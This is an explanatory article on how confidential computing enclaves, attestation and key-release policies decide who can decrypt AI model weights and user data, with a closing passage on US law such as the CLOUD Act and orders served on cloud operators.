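# Why confidential computing protects tenants from cloud operators but not data owners from compulsion

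## What confidential computing is and whom it was built to keep out

Confidential computing is a way of running software so that the people who operate the machine cannot read the data being processed. Chipmakers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA build the protection into their processors, and cloud companies rent out machines that have it. It appeals to organisations in fields such as medicine, finance and government that would otherwise keep their secrets on their own premises, and more recently to developers of AI models. The technique was designed to prevent snooping, but it also limits what a government can get by serving a legal order on the cloud company, which has no readable copy of the customer's data to hand over. The customer still decides what may decrypt the data, and the hardware does not stop a customer from complying with a court order to decrypt it.

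### Why a cloud company could read its customers' data

Engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in a computer's memory while a program works on it). Encryption has long protected data at rest and in transit. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor normally needs unencrypted data to add numbers or compare names. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, avoids this problem in principle. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, judged it too immature for the scale and speed that running a large AI model demands.

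Suppose a hospital rents a machine in a cloud company's data centre to search its patient records for drug side effects. The hospital is the tenant, and the cloud company is the cloud operator, or host. The hospital gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with other tenants under the control of a program called a hypervisor. According to Intel, the hypervisor and the host's operating system ordinarily have full access to the memory of the virtual machines they run. The hospital can encrypt its files in transit and on the cloud company's disks, but during the analysis the decrypted records are in memory, where a technician with the right privileges could copy them.

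The hospital presumably has a contract that forbids this. In *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, Russinovich, Costa and colleagues list reasons a tenant might want more than a contract: other tenants on the same machine, software bugs, dishonest data-centre staff, and doubts about whether the provider will follow its own policies. They write that some tenants also fear "subpoenas and other legal attacks" in the countries where the cloud operates. Confidential computing was therefore meant to address legal demands too, specifically orders sent to the cloud company.

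### From enclave to key

The remedy starts with an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is an isolated part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators cannot read. The processor itself blocks access from outside, however privileged the software that attempts it. Debugging features that would let an outsider watch the program run are turned off. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, notes that the host still creates, pauses and destroys the virtual machine and can deny it processor time, memory or bandwidth at any time, so the cloud company could stop the hospital's analysis even though it couldn't read it.

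Most of an enclave's data sits in ordinary memory chips outside the processor, where memory encryption protects it. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor fetches data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that workload. The program then works on the decrypted data inside the enclave, and the processor encrypts the result before sending it back to memory. The keys stay in hardware, where no software on the machine can reach them, so a technician who dumps the memory of the hospital's enclave gets ciphertext.

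The cloud company loads the hospital's enclave, so it could put in a doctored program that sends the records elsewhere. Measurement is meant to detect this. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of its code and settings, a short number that nobody can feasibly reproduce with different contents. Li, Yang and colleagues note in *SoK*, a survey of enclave designs, that when the enclave is a whole virtual machine, the hardware usually measures only the first piece of start-up software, which must then check the operating system and applications that load after it. ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud company's confidential virtual machines let a tenant verify this whole chain, because the cloud company supplies some of the earliest code.

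Attestation carries the measurement to the hospital. The standard account of the exchange comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), and for the hospital it would run roughly like this:

1. The hospital's own computer opens a secure connection and sends a fresh challenge, a number it has never used before.
2. The software on the rented machine passes the challenge to the trusted hardware.
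3. The hardware gathers its evidence, including the measurement, and signs it together with the challenge.
4. The hospital's computer checks the signature, confirms that the challenge is there (so that nobody has replayed an old report), and compares the measurement with its reference values, the list of measurements the hospital has approved.

The chipmaker provisions each processor with an attestation key and endorses that key with its own root key, so the hospital can trace the signature back to Intel or AMD. The hospital therefore has to trust the chipmaker, rather than the cloud company, about what is running.

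The last component is the key management service (KMS), which holds decryption keys and controls their use and release. The hospital cannot hide the key inside its program, because the host receives the program unencrypted and could extract the key. The enclave therefore starts without it. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the enclave sends the KMS a signed attestation document containing a temporary public key. The KMS verifies the document, encrypts the data key with that public key and sends back the result, which only the enclave can decrypt. The enclave can then use the data key to decrypt the patient records. In this example, the hospital writes the key-release policy, which specifies which enclaves or people may obtain the key.

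### What the hardware isolates

Intel's older technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), isolates part of an application in an enclave. According to Intel's *Software Guard Extensions*, only code inside the enclave can reach the data, which shuts out other software in the same virtual machine as well as the cloud company's administrators. Programmers must split their applications in two or use a framework that does it for them. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software can usually run without changes.

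AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) also isolates a whole virtual machine. A separate secure processor on the chip manages a different encryption key for each virtual machine. The first version of the technology encrypted the virtual machine's memory, and the next added encryption of its processor registers. SNP added protection against a hypervisor that tampers with memory by replaying old contents or remapping addresses.

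Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in AI, but they have their own memory, which a CPU's enclave does not cover, so a model would be unprotected while the GPU ran it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) dates NVIDIA's support for confidential computing to its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the GPU as an extension of a virtual machine that an Intel or AMD processor already protects. The isolated unit is therefore that virtual machine plus one or more whole GPUs that no other tenant shares. Traffic between GPUs is unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, but the later Blackwell generation encrypts it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in the Vera Rubin NVL72 system.

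The size of the protected unit affects who is inside it. Russinovich and colleagues observe that the administrator of a confidential virtual machine has full read and write control over it. This is the tenant's administrator, the person at the hospital who installed the software and has the password. SGX and designs that run a small measured container inside the virtual machine protect smaller units that include fewer people. Whichever unit the hospital picks, the cloud company's staff are outside it.

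### The Consortium's definition and threat model

The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by running the computation in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The industry generally follows its vocabulary. The Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes three levels. At the first, a tenant rents a confidential virtual machine but never checks an attestation report. The paper treats this as a useful entry level that does not meet the definition, because nothing stops the data from reaching a compromised or misconfigured machine. At the second, a key management system (KMS) or similar system checks the virtual machine before releasing anything to it, but nobody measures the applications inside. At the third,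 which the Consortium regards as baseline adoption, attestation identifies the exact application, and the virtual machine has no remote logins or command shells through which anyone could alter it.

The Consortium's stated goal is more modest than the marketing around confidential computing. It wants to reduce the ability of a platform's "owner/operator/pwner" to access data and code in an enclave until the attempt is no longer "economically or logically viable". ("Pwner" is slang for someone who has hacked in and taken control.) The "owner" here is the host, who owns the machines. The owner of a secret is a different party, whose secret the enclave protects and who sets the terms of its decryption. For patient records, that is the hospital.

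The Consortium divides possible attacks as follows.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Attacks by software or firmware on the host, including the hypervisor and other tenants' programs | Sophisticated physical attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope |
| Attacks on the attestation exchange or on the transfer of programs and data | Tampering with the processor during manufacture, or when the maker generates or injects its keys |
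| Attacks on the cryptography | Denial of service |
| Basic physical attacks, such as reading chilled memory chips, monitoring a bus or plugging a device into a port | |
| Crude supply-chain changes, such as an added debugging port | |

Side channels are clues, such as timing or power use, that let an observer infer what a program is doing. They are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the set of threats that confidential computing is meant to stop. The Consortium treats confidentiality as depending on their absence and divides responsibility for preventing them among chipmakers, other vendors and application developers. Li and colleagues report that makers of commercial enclaves typically exclude side channels that exploit a processor's internal workings from the attacks they aim to stop.

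The Consortium qualifies its goal by noting that what counts as a viable attack depends on the attacker, and that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently from everyone else. ANSSI considers the technology inadequate against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and it tells users who distrust their provider that much to change provider or run their own hardware. How much a determined host could extract depends on physical access and flaws in the chips, and it affects what a government could make a host do. But both warnings concern someone who breaks in. Neither column of the table includes an owner whom a court orders to use its own keys. These threat models come closest to coercion in ANSSI's last category of attacker, which includes those with "a very high power to coerce suppliers", but there the party under pressure is the chipmaker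 or someone in its supply chain.

### The word "unauthorized"

The omission follows from how the Consortium words its guarantees. An enclave must give some assurance of three properties. Data confidentiality means that unauthorized entities cannot view data in use within the enclave. Data integrity means that they cannot add, remove or alter that data, and code integrity means that they cannot do so to the code. All three restrict "unauthorized entities", which the Consortium says could be the infrastructure owner, service providers, administrators, the host's operating system and hypervisor, any other program on the host, and anyone else with physical access to the machine.

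Everyone on that list either belongs to the host's side or has got hold of the host's equipment. The party that grants authorization is not on it, because an enclave that kept data from everybody, including whoever put the data in, would be useless. Intel makes the same distinction in *Trust Domain Extensions*, promising to limit access to software or administrators "with explicit permission", which somebody has to give. Russinovich and colleagues present tenants' ability to "retain full control over their secrets" as the selling point.

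The Consortium also says that the owner of some data must trust at least two parties, the hardware manufacturer and whoever is responsible for the code in the enclave. Attestation proves which code is running, but not that the code keeps data confidential. If the hospital approves a program that writes every patient record to an unencrypted file, the processor will measure that program correctly, sign an accurate report about it and run it, and the KMS will release the key because the measurement is on the approved list. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its guidance for protecting AI models on other companies' premises, likewise states that the design does not protect against a malicious program image from the model's own provider or a compromised administrator of the system that releases keys.

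Confidential computing can also protect an organisation from its own people. The Consortium lists reduced exposure to insiders, such as system administrators, among the benefits of its third level, and a hospital could arrange things so that no single employee can read the records. The hospital would then have withheld authorization from some of its staff, but as an institution it could still approve different code or a different rule later, unless it took further steps to give up that ability.

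### Three parties and two secrets in AI

The hospital example has one secret and one owner, but AI usually has more of both. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, a computer runs a trained model on it, a process called inference. The model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a readable copy of them can run or alter the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to the computation. The model owner, usually the developer that trained the model, wants to keep the weights secret. The data owner, or user, wants to keep the question and answer secret. The service provider supplies the machines, or a ready-made inference service, and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot read either secret. Inference requires the weights, the question and the answer to be in decrypted form in the same place. In the design of such a system,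 each party treats the others as threats.

The model weights and the user's data have different owners, and a company can own one and be kept out of the other. A developer that runs its chatbot on rented machines owns the weights and is the cloud company's tenant. Whether it can also read what users type depends on the system's design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting weights and protecting user data as independent features, and a system may have either without the other. A claim that the operator cannot read protected data is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which operator and whether the data is the weights, the user's data or both.

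### Theft and compulsion

A thief or hacker has to get past the defences to take a secret without the consent of whoever controls it. Compulsion is a legal demand, backed by penalties, that a party hand something over, help the authorities or build something for them. The person who complies uses access they already have.

A technician who requests a tenant's data from outside the enclave gets only ciphertext, whether he is stealing the data or obeying a warrant. A defence against dishonest hosts therefore also works against honest hosts under orders, with no extra engineering. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* forecasts that leading AI companies will adopt services of this kind and asserts that user queries then "can't be accessed by the provider or compelled by a subpoena". Preventing access by the provider is a design goal, but the claim about subpoenas follows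 only for those addressed to the provider. A user who keeps a readable chat history can also be subpoenaed for it.

In the hospital example, what prosecutors can obtain depends on who receives their order, even though the data and hardware are the same. Suppose they want the records of three patients. If they serve the order on the cloud company, and the company has no other way to get the keys, it can hand over encrypted files and switch off the machine, but it cannot see inside it. If they serve the order on the hospital, which is both tenant and data owner, the hospital can have its KMS decrypt the files, approve a small program that exports the three records, or print them from the originals on its own premises. Every check passes because the hospital is entitled to make these requests.

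An AI developer that rents its computers is in the same position as the hospital when it comes to protecting its weights. One that runs its own data centre is in a worse position. The main premise of confidential computing, in Intel's words, is that those who control the platform and those who have data on it are "two separate entities". When one company is both, its enclaves may still stop a thief or a rogue employee, but there is no separate host that could receive an order for the weights and be unable to comply.

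## Who decides what can decrypt a protected secret

The hospital can obey the prosecutors because its KMS acts on the hospital's instructions. An AI developer that runs its model on rented machines has the same power over its weights. It stores the weights encrypted and sets the rule by which the KMS releases the key to an enclave.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The developer starts by encrypting the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the common practice of envelope encryption, in which a data encryption key encrypts the weights and a key encryption key encrypts ("wraps") the data encryption key. The key encryption key stays in the KMS. The developer can store the wrapped data key with the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who copied both would still need a later breach of the KMS or a breakthrough in codebreaking to decrypt the weights.

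Running the model then takes seven steps, which follow the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design with the usual freshness check added:

1. The host starts an enclave and loads the developer's program into it. The program is a generic loader that can fetch, decrypt and run a model, and it contains no secrets.
2. The hardware measures the program.
3. The program copies in the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, and opens an encrypted connection to the KMS. The enclave has no network connection of its own, so its messages pass through relay software that the host runs.
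4. The program generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves the enclave. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the measurement, the public key and a marker of freshness.
5. The KMS receives the document and the wrapped data key. It checks the signature and the freshness marker, and looks for the measurement among its reference values.
6. If every check succeeds, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
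7. The program recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The host carries every message between the enclave and the KMS, so it could keep a copy of the reply in step 6, but only the private key inside the enclave can decrypt that copy. If the host swapped in its own public key, the signature would no longer match, because the hardware signed the enclave's public key together with the measurement. Intel's SGX has supported this binding from the start. In *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), the enclave puts a hash of its temporary public key into a field of the report that the processor signs.

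### The release rule

The checks in step 5 fit on one line. Let σ be the signature on the attestation document, n the marker of freshness, m the measurement and R the set of reference values. Then:

release the key ⇔ Valid(σ) ∧ Fresh(n) ∧ m ∈ R

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is a member of".

Valid(σ) holds when the signature traces back to the chipmaker's root key. Fresh(n) holds when the document is recent enough. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference text by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, describes three ways to establish freshness. The checking party can send a challenge, as the hospital's computer did. The enclave can include a timestamp, though many enclaves have no trustworthy clock inside them. Or a separate service can broadcast a new identifier at intervals,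 and the checking party accepts only documents that contain a recent one. All three leave a small gap, because the machine's state might change just after the hardware signs the document.

The condition m ∈ R is the simplest version of the comparison. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a policy to require one exact value, accept a range (such as any firmware above a certain version), or check one reported fact against another. In every version somebody has to choose the acceptable values, so whether m belongs to R depends on that choice. Valid(σ) and Fresh(n), by contrast, are facts about a machine and a message, and faking them takes a break-in or a flaw. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar distinction between trustworthiness, a quality of a system, and trust, a choice someone makes about it.

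Many KMSs also answer people. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a KMS changes the condition for decrypting a model from knowing the key to "having authorization in the KMS API policy". If H is the set of people and accounts with permission to decrypt directly, the full rule becomes:

release the key ⇔ (Valid(σ) ∧ Fresh(n) ∧ m ∈ R) ∨ (requester ∈ H)

where ∨ means "or". A careful developer keeps H empty, so that only enclaves can obtain the key. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even when the policy itself is correct, whoever has permission to edit it "can technically decrypt" the model.

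An administrator with editing rights can easily extract the weights while every component works as intended. She writes a short program that obtains the data key, decrypts the weights and saves them to an ordinary disk. She computes the program's measurement, m′, adds it to R and starts the program in an enclave on any machine with genuine hardware. The signature is valid, the attestation is fresh and m′ is in R, so the KMS releases the key. She could instead add her own account to H. She also needs the encrypted weight file, but the design assumes that this file can sit in ordinary storage.

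### Who writes the list

Birkholz and colleagues give names to the roles in attestation, which make it easier to see who does what:

- The attester produces evidence about itself. Here it is the enclave together with the hardware that measures it.
- The verifier appraises that evidence.
- The relying party acts on the verifier's result, in this case by releasing a key.
- The reference value provider supplies the values against which the verifier compares the evidence.
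- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign.

There are also two owners, usually administrators, who configure the rules that the verifier and the relying party apply.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Birkholz and colleagues list the use case of a manufacturer that sells devices containing a machine learning model and wants to hide the model from attackers, possibly including the customer. The device is the attester. The manufacturer's server is the relying party and releases either the model or the key to it, and the customer has no say in that decision.

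The developer's position on a rented machine is much the same. Its KMS usually acts as both verifier and relying party, and its staff configure both. The developer also supplies the reference values, since it built the loader and knows the measurement. The chipmaker is the endorser. The cloud company provides the machine the attester runs on but has no part in the appraisal. So the developer writes both R and the rules for applying it.

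A developer can give some of this power to another company, for example by using its verification service. The enclave may then collect a signed result from the verifier and present it to the KMS, or the KMS may forward the evidence to the verifier and wait for an answer. In both arrangements, a false "pass" from the verifier unlocks the key.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify the appraisal policies, endorsements or reference values compromises the integrity of the whole process. The developer can change two of these without an attack, because it is authorized to set the appraisal policy as the verifier's owner and supplies the reference values as the reference value provider. The chipmaker supplies the endorsements.

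### Four points of control

A party that wants to read the weights needs either a readable copy or the key to decrypt the encrypted file. It may already hold the key, or it may get the KMS to release it. If the current key-release policy doesn't allow that, the party can change the policy or get a new program accepted under it. The four points of control are therefore readable copies, keys, the key-release policy and the approved code.

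A design shuts a party out of a secret only if that party has no readable copy, no key, and no power to change the key-release policy or get new code approved. For example, a developer that deletes its readable copies and never handles a key can still recover its weights if it can add one line to R.

Readable copies are easy to overlook because they lie outside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that when training finishes on ordinary machines, the unencrypted weights exist in the developer's storage before anyone encrypts them, and that an insecure backup can defeat the whole scheme. They suggest destroying the unencrypted copy after provisioning, and for the most dangerous models they raise the possibility of keeping the weights even from the developer. An approved program with an export command poses the same problem, because anyone allowed to use the command can get a readable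 copy.

Someone with no right to edit R can still control the code that the policy approves, for example by building the program. A measurement identifies a compiled file, but the people who approve it have usually read the source code it supposedly came from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that if the developer alone compiles the program, neither the cloud company nor the user can be sure that the developer has not added a function that reveals their data. If the cloud company compiles it, the developer has the same worry about its own weights. The cleanest remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the resulting files are identical. The alternatives are to compare the compiled file with the source using analysis tools, or to use a program that an independent project maintains and others have checked.

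Another way is to run code that the hardware never measured. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's own hosting system, which runs many containers (packaged applications) inside one confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures the virtual machine at launch, before anyone knows which containers will run in it, so different containers have the same attestation. If the KMS relied on that measurement alone, any container could fetch the secrets meant for any other, and anyone able to start a container could run new code without changing m. Confidential AI therefore had to add a separate identity for each workload.

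The table applies the test to model weights in a case where the developer rents its machines, runs its own KMS away from the cloud company, approves programs by exact measurement and uses a loader with no export command.

| Party | Readable copy? | Key? | Can change the policy? | Can get new code approved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | No | No | No | No | Shut out |
| Developer | Usually, from training | Yes, through its KMS | Yes | Yes | Has access |
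| User | No | No | No | No | Shut out |
| Chipmaker | No | No | No | No | Shut out, if its hardware and signing keys are sound |

The chipmaker needs the qualification because Valid(σ) depends on the chipmaker's keys. Anyone who could sign with them could produce an attestation that reports an approved measurement for a machine that is not running an enclave. The four points describe who has control while the hardware works as designed. They don't cover what someone could gain by breaking the hardware, which also matters for the host.

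The rows are different for the questions that users type. The user has a readable copy, and the chipmaker's position is unchanged. The host's position depends on where decryption happens. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements. In one, the service provider decrypts each question on arrival and passes it to the enclave, so the provider can read every question. In the other, the user's device checks the attestation and encrypts the question to a key that only the enclave holds.

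That second arrangement shuts out the host, but the developer may still be able to read the user's questions. It wrote the program that handles them, and it could write a new version that records them. The new version would receive questions only if the user's device accepted its measurement. If the device accepts whatever the developer has most recently approved, the developer can get new code approved and so fails the test. Some services therefore publish a log of every approved program so that outsiders can spot a change.

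### Where the KMS runs

The "No" entries in the host's row depend on the KMS being somewhere the host cannot control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it.

A cloud-native KMS is a service that the cloud company sells and that runs under the developer's account. It is the most convenient choice, since some of these services can already check attestation documents. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrates the risk with an example on Amazon's cloud. An attacker takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them and grants himself permission to decrypt, which the paper calls "a simple policy edit". The cloud company also has physical and network access to the KMS. According to the paper, it could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, which would break the assurance that confidential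 computing was meant to give.

A developer can thus rent excellent enclaves and still leave the host in control of the keys and the policy, two of the four points of control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the same warning about a KMS controlled by anyone other than the model's owner, if only software policies protect it. A legal order addressed to that party could then reach the keys.

An owner-run KMS sits on a machine belonging to the developer, perhaps in a different company's cloud or on its own premises. This prevents someone who has taken over the cloud account from editing the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that it removes the danger of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong, because somebody at the developer still administers the KMS and an attacker could target that person instead. The developer also takes on the hard engineering of securing the connection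 across an outside network, protecting the keys and validating attestation documents correctly. A mistake in the validation could let a malicious program pass as an approved one.

The KMS can also run inside the enclave, alongside the program that serves the model. The key encryption key then originates inside the protected memory and never leaves it, so no employee of the host or the developer handles it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a RAND report on securing model weights in effect requires this placement at its two highest security levels, which it designed for thieves with the resources of a state. But some virtual-machine enclaves have no persistent storage and cannot regenerate the same secret after a restart, so the developer may have to keep the KMS running continuously and hold the keys in its encrypted memory.

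Putting the KMS in an enclave means that no person holds the key, but this settles only one of the four points. Somebody still chose the KMS program and the rule it applies. A developer that can install a new version that inherits the old keys can also change the rule.

Wherever the KMS runs, the developer can log each decryption to trace misuse and, for especially risky models, keep the KMS offline until an enclave needs a key. Both precautions hinder thieves, but the developer can switch the KMS back on at any time.

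### Approving a program or approving its signer

Approval by exact measurement is strict. Changing a single character of a program gives it a new measurement, so each bug fix needs a new entry in R. A busy software team might prefer to approve anything that carries its own digital signature. If S is the set of trusted signers, the condition m ∈ R then becomes:

signer of the program ∈ S

Intel's SGX offers both kinds of approval in a feature called sealing. When an enclave shuts down, the data in its protected memory disappears. To keep any of it, the enclave gets a sealing key from the processor, encrypts the data with it and stores the result on an ordinary disk. Intel (2016) explains that the processor derives this key from the enclave's identity and from secrets set in the processor's circuits during manufacture, one of which Intel does not know. The processor, not a KMS, applies the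 rule, and the programmer chooses which of two identities to base it on.

Anati and colleagues define the Enclave Identity, which Intel calls MRENCLAVE, as a hash of a log that records the code and data loaded into the enclave, their positions in memory and their security settings. If the programmer seals data to this identity, only an exact copy of the program can obtain the key, so even a corrected version cannot. Anati and colleagues consider this useful when old data should become inaccessible after someone discovers a flaw, as with a password that the service can cancel and reissue.

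The Signing Identity (MRSIGNER) is a hash of the public key of the enclave's signer, typically the company that built it. When the enclave starts, the processor checks the signature and records this hash. All enclaves from one signer share it. If the programmer seals data to the Signing Identity, a later version of the program can obtain the same sealing key and read the older version's data. According to Intel, a different application from the same company can also do this. The simpler of Intel's sealing functions uses the Signing Identity by default.

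The signer can therefore give new code access to existing secrets. Suppose an enclave seals the data key for a set of weights to the Signing Identity in January. In June, the company that signed that enclave signs a new one whose only job is to unseal the key and print it. The company has to run the new enclave on the same processor, because the sealing key is unique to that processor. If it does, the processor verifies that the same signer signed the new enclave and supplies the sealing key, without anyone having edited a list of permitted enclaves.

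SGX puts one limit on this. The signer can give each enclave a security version number, and an enclave can request sealing keys for its own version or earlier ones, but not later ones. An old program with a known flaw therefore cannot read data sealed by its replacement. But the signer can still release a new program with a higher number, and that program can request the keys to the older data.

Old programs are a danger under approval by measurement too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack called "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", in which the attacker runs a genuine enclave program that the developer has retired because of a flaw. If the program's measurement is still in R, the KMS will release the key to it, and the attacker can use the flaw to take over the program. A working system therefore needs somebody who can remove entries from R as well as add them.

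The choice between measurement and signer makes little difference to the host as long as it can neither edit R nor sign for the developer. For the developer, the choice determines how a new program can be approved. With exact measurements, approving one requires editing R, which leaves a trace if the KMS keeps a log that the editor cannot erase. With signer approval, anyone with the signing key can approve one. The developer could give up both powers by permanently freezing R, but then it could never repair a faulty loader.

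### How NVIDIA divides control

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for running proprietary AI models on a customer's premises shows how a commercial design allocates these powers. A customer such as a bank wants the model close to its data, while the model's provider wants the bank to use the weights without being able to copy them. In NVIDIA's design, the model arrives encrypted and the key is released only after attestation. NVIDIA says the provider therefore "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code."

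NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential virtual machines sets out what each party controls and what the design withholds from it. These are the five rows that bear most on the keys:

| Party | Controls | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the contents of the virtual machine image, the encryption of the model and the key-release policy | The enterprise's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
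| Enterprise data owner | Approved users, data handling and retention | Unencrypted weights, model keys and the model's internals |
| Platform operator | The physical host, firmware updates, launch of the virtual machine, networking and storage | Unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Confidential computing software provider | Start-up code for the image, attestation software and measurement tools | Production model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
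| Key-release authority | Reference values, verification policy, key-release policy and KMS configuration | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |

In this design, only the model provider both supplies the program and sets the terms on which the program gets the key. The design keeps the bank's systems and data from the provider but does not try to keep the weights from it. The provider has everything in the four-point test, while the bank can own the building, the servers and the network and still have no access to the weights.

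NVIDIA divides responsibility for the key-release policy between two parties. The model owner defines the approved measurements and release conditions, while the key-release authority holds the reference values, enforces the policy and audits each release. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for container deployments is more explicit about the owner's role, listing "approved measurements" among the things that the model provider owns or controls. If the provider runs the key-release authority itself, one company controls both the policy and the release of the key. If it hires the confidential computing software company to run it, that company gains control of production keys and becomes another party that could decrypt the model.

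The bank controls its own data differently. Its records go into a program that the model provider built, and NVIDIA says that neither side needs unrestricted access to the other's source code. Instead, they agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network routes and logging rules, although NVIDIA accepts that some high-assurance deployments may still need a source review, an outside audit or evidence of a reproducible build. Without one of those, the bank can confirm that the approved program is running but has limited means of knowing what it does. The bank's control over outgoing connections probably protects it better, because a program that secretly recorded its questions would still have to send the recording out of the building.

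### The Weight Custody Manifest

Another recent design records who controls what in a file that accompanies the model. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 as an open standard in developer preview. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard responds to pressure on AI companies to hand valuable models to customers who insist on running them on infrastructure they control, including clouds that stay within one country's borders. Once the weights leave, the model's builder has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it.

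Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes how a signed manifest controls which programs can decrypt a model in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies a particular set of weights and contains a policy, which includes the accepted measurements and the hardware evidence a machine must supply. The builder and the custodian that operates the key-release service both sign the manifest. To get the key, a program requests a single-use challenge from the service and returns an attestation bound to the challenge and to a temporary public key. If the policy calls for a GPU, the evidence must cover the GPU too. If the checks succeed, the service encrypts the model key so that only that program can open it.

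This is the same release rule, but it specifies more formally who writes R. The builder and the custodian write it together, so neither can produce a validly signed list alone. Valid signatures are not enough, because a customer could present a different manifest that is also validly signed. The key-release service therefore accepts only a manifest whose identity the service's operator has fixed in advance, so whoever configures the service also chooses the manifest.

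The builder also keeps control after the key is released. The program must renew its authorization on a schedule, and if the authorization lapses, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique concedes that a state change in a Python program does not prove that a production machine has erased its memory.

All of these restrictions apply to the customer. As Siddique told Pogorelec, "WCM protects the model from the customer." The builder can still agree on a new manifest with the custodian, and the mechanism doesn't require the builder to destroy the readable weights it had before encryption.

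The public evidence that the standard works is limited, despite the number of tests. In Siddique's demonstration, the software releases a key to a program with an approved measurement and refuses one with a changed measurement, reporting that the measurement is not on the accepted list. Pogorelec points out that the demonstration runs the key-release service and the program requesting the key in one ordinary Python process, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. It uses no enclave and loads no weights. The 91 public tests all pass, but they check signatures against invented certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. They show that the software handles m ∈ R correctly and that its signature logic works on made-up inputs, but they cannot show that the Valid(σ) check works with evidence from a real chip.

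OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That would be better evidence, but a builder would still have to test the machines it planned to use. Even a successful test would leave a problem that Pogorelec singles out. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can produce valid signatures, and the key-release service cannot tell them from the chip's own.

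## When the order is served on the cloud operator

A hospital or AI developer that runs its own KMS away from the cloud leaves the host with no readable copy, no key, and no power over the policy or the approved code. Suppose a government then orders the host to hand over the data. The argument that it will get nothing readable runs as follows:

1. An order to produce data covers only what its recipient has or controls.
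2. The host has encrypted files and encrypted memory, and it does not control the keys.
3. The order does not oblige the host to acquire a means of decryption that it lacks.
4. Therefore the host can hand over only ciphertext.

US law supports limiting an order to what its recipient has or controls. Whether the cloud operator has the keys depends on where the tenant put them. It is unsettled whether a court could make the operator build a way in.

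### What a provider possesses or controls

The current US rule grew out of a dispute about emails in Ireland. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets investigators with a warrant obtain the contents of a customer's account from a service provider. In a drugs case, Microsoft produced the emails it stored in the United States but refused to fetch others from a server in Ireland. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"*, recount that Microsoft compared itself to a caretaker, arguing that a court might make a bank hand over its own business records held overseas, but could not make it empty a safe deposit box that a customer rented there. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which adopted the government's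 position.

The CLOUD Act added section 2713 to title 18 of the US Code. The section, published by govinfo as *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires providers to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world the data is. It covers any "remote computing service", meaning a company that offers the public computer storage or processing, such as a host that rents machines to a hospital or an AI developer.

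Investigators need a warrant to get the contents of an account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a judge must find probable cause to believe that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. A government could not use such a warrant just to get a copy of a developer's model weights.

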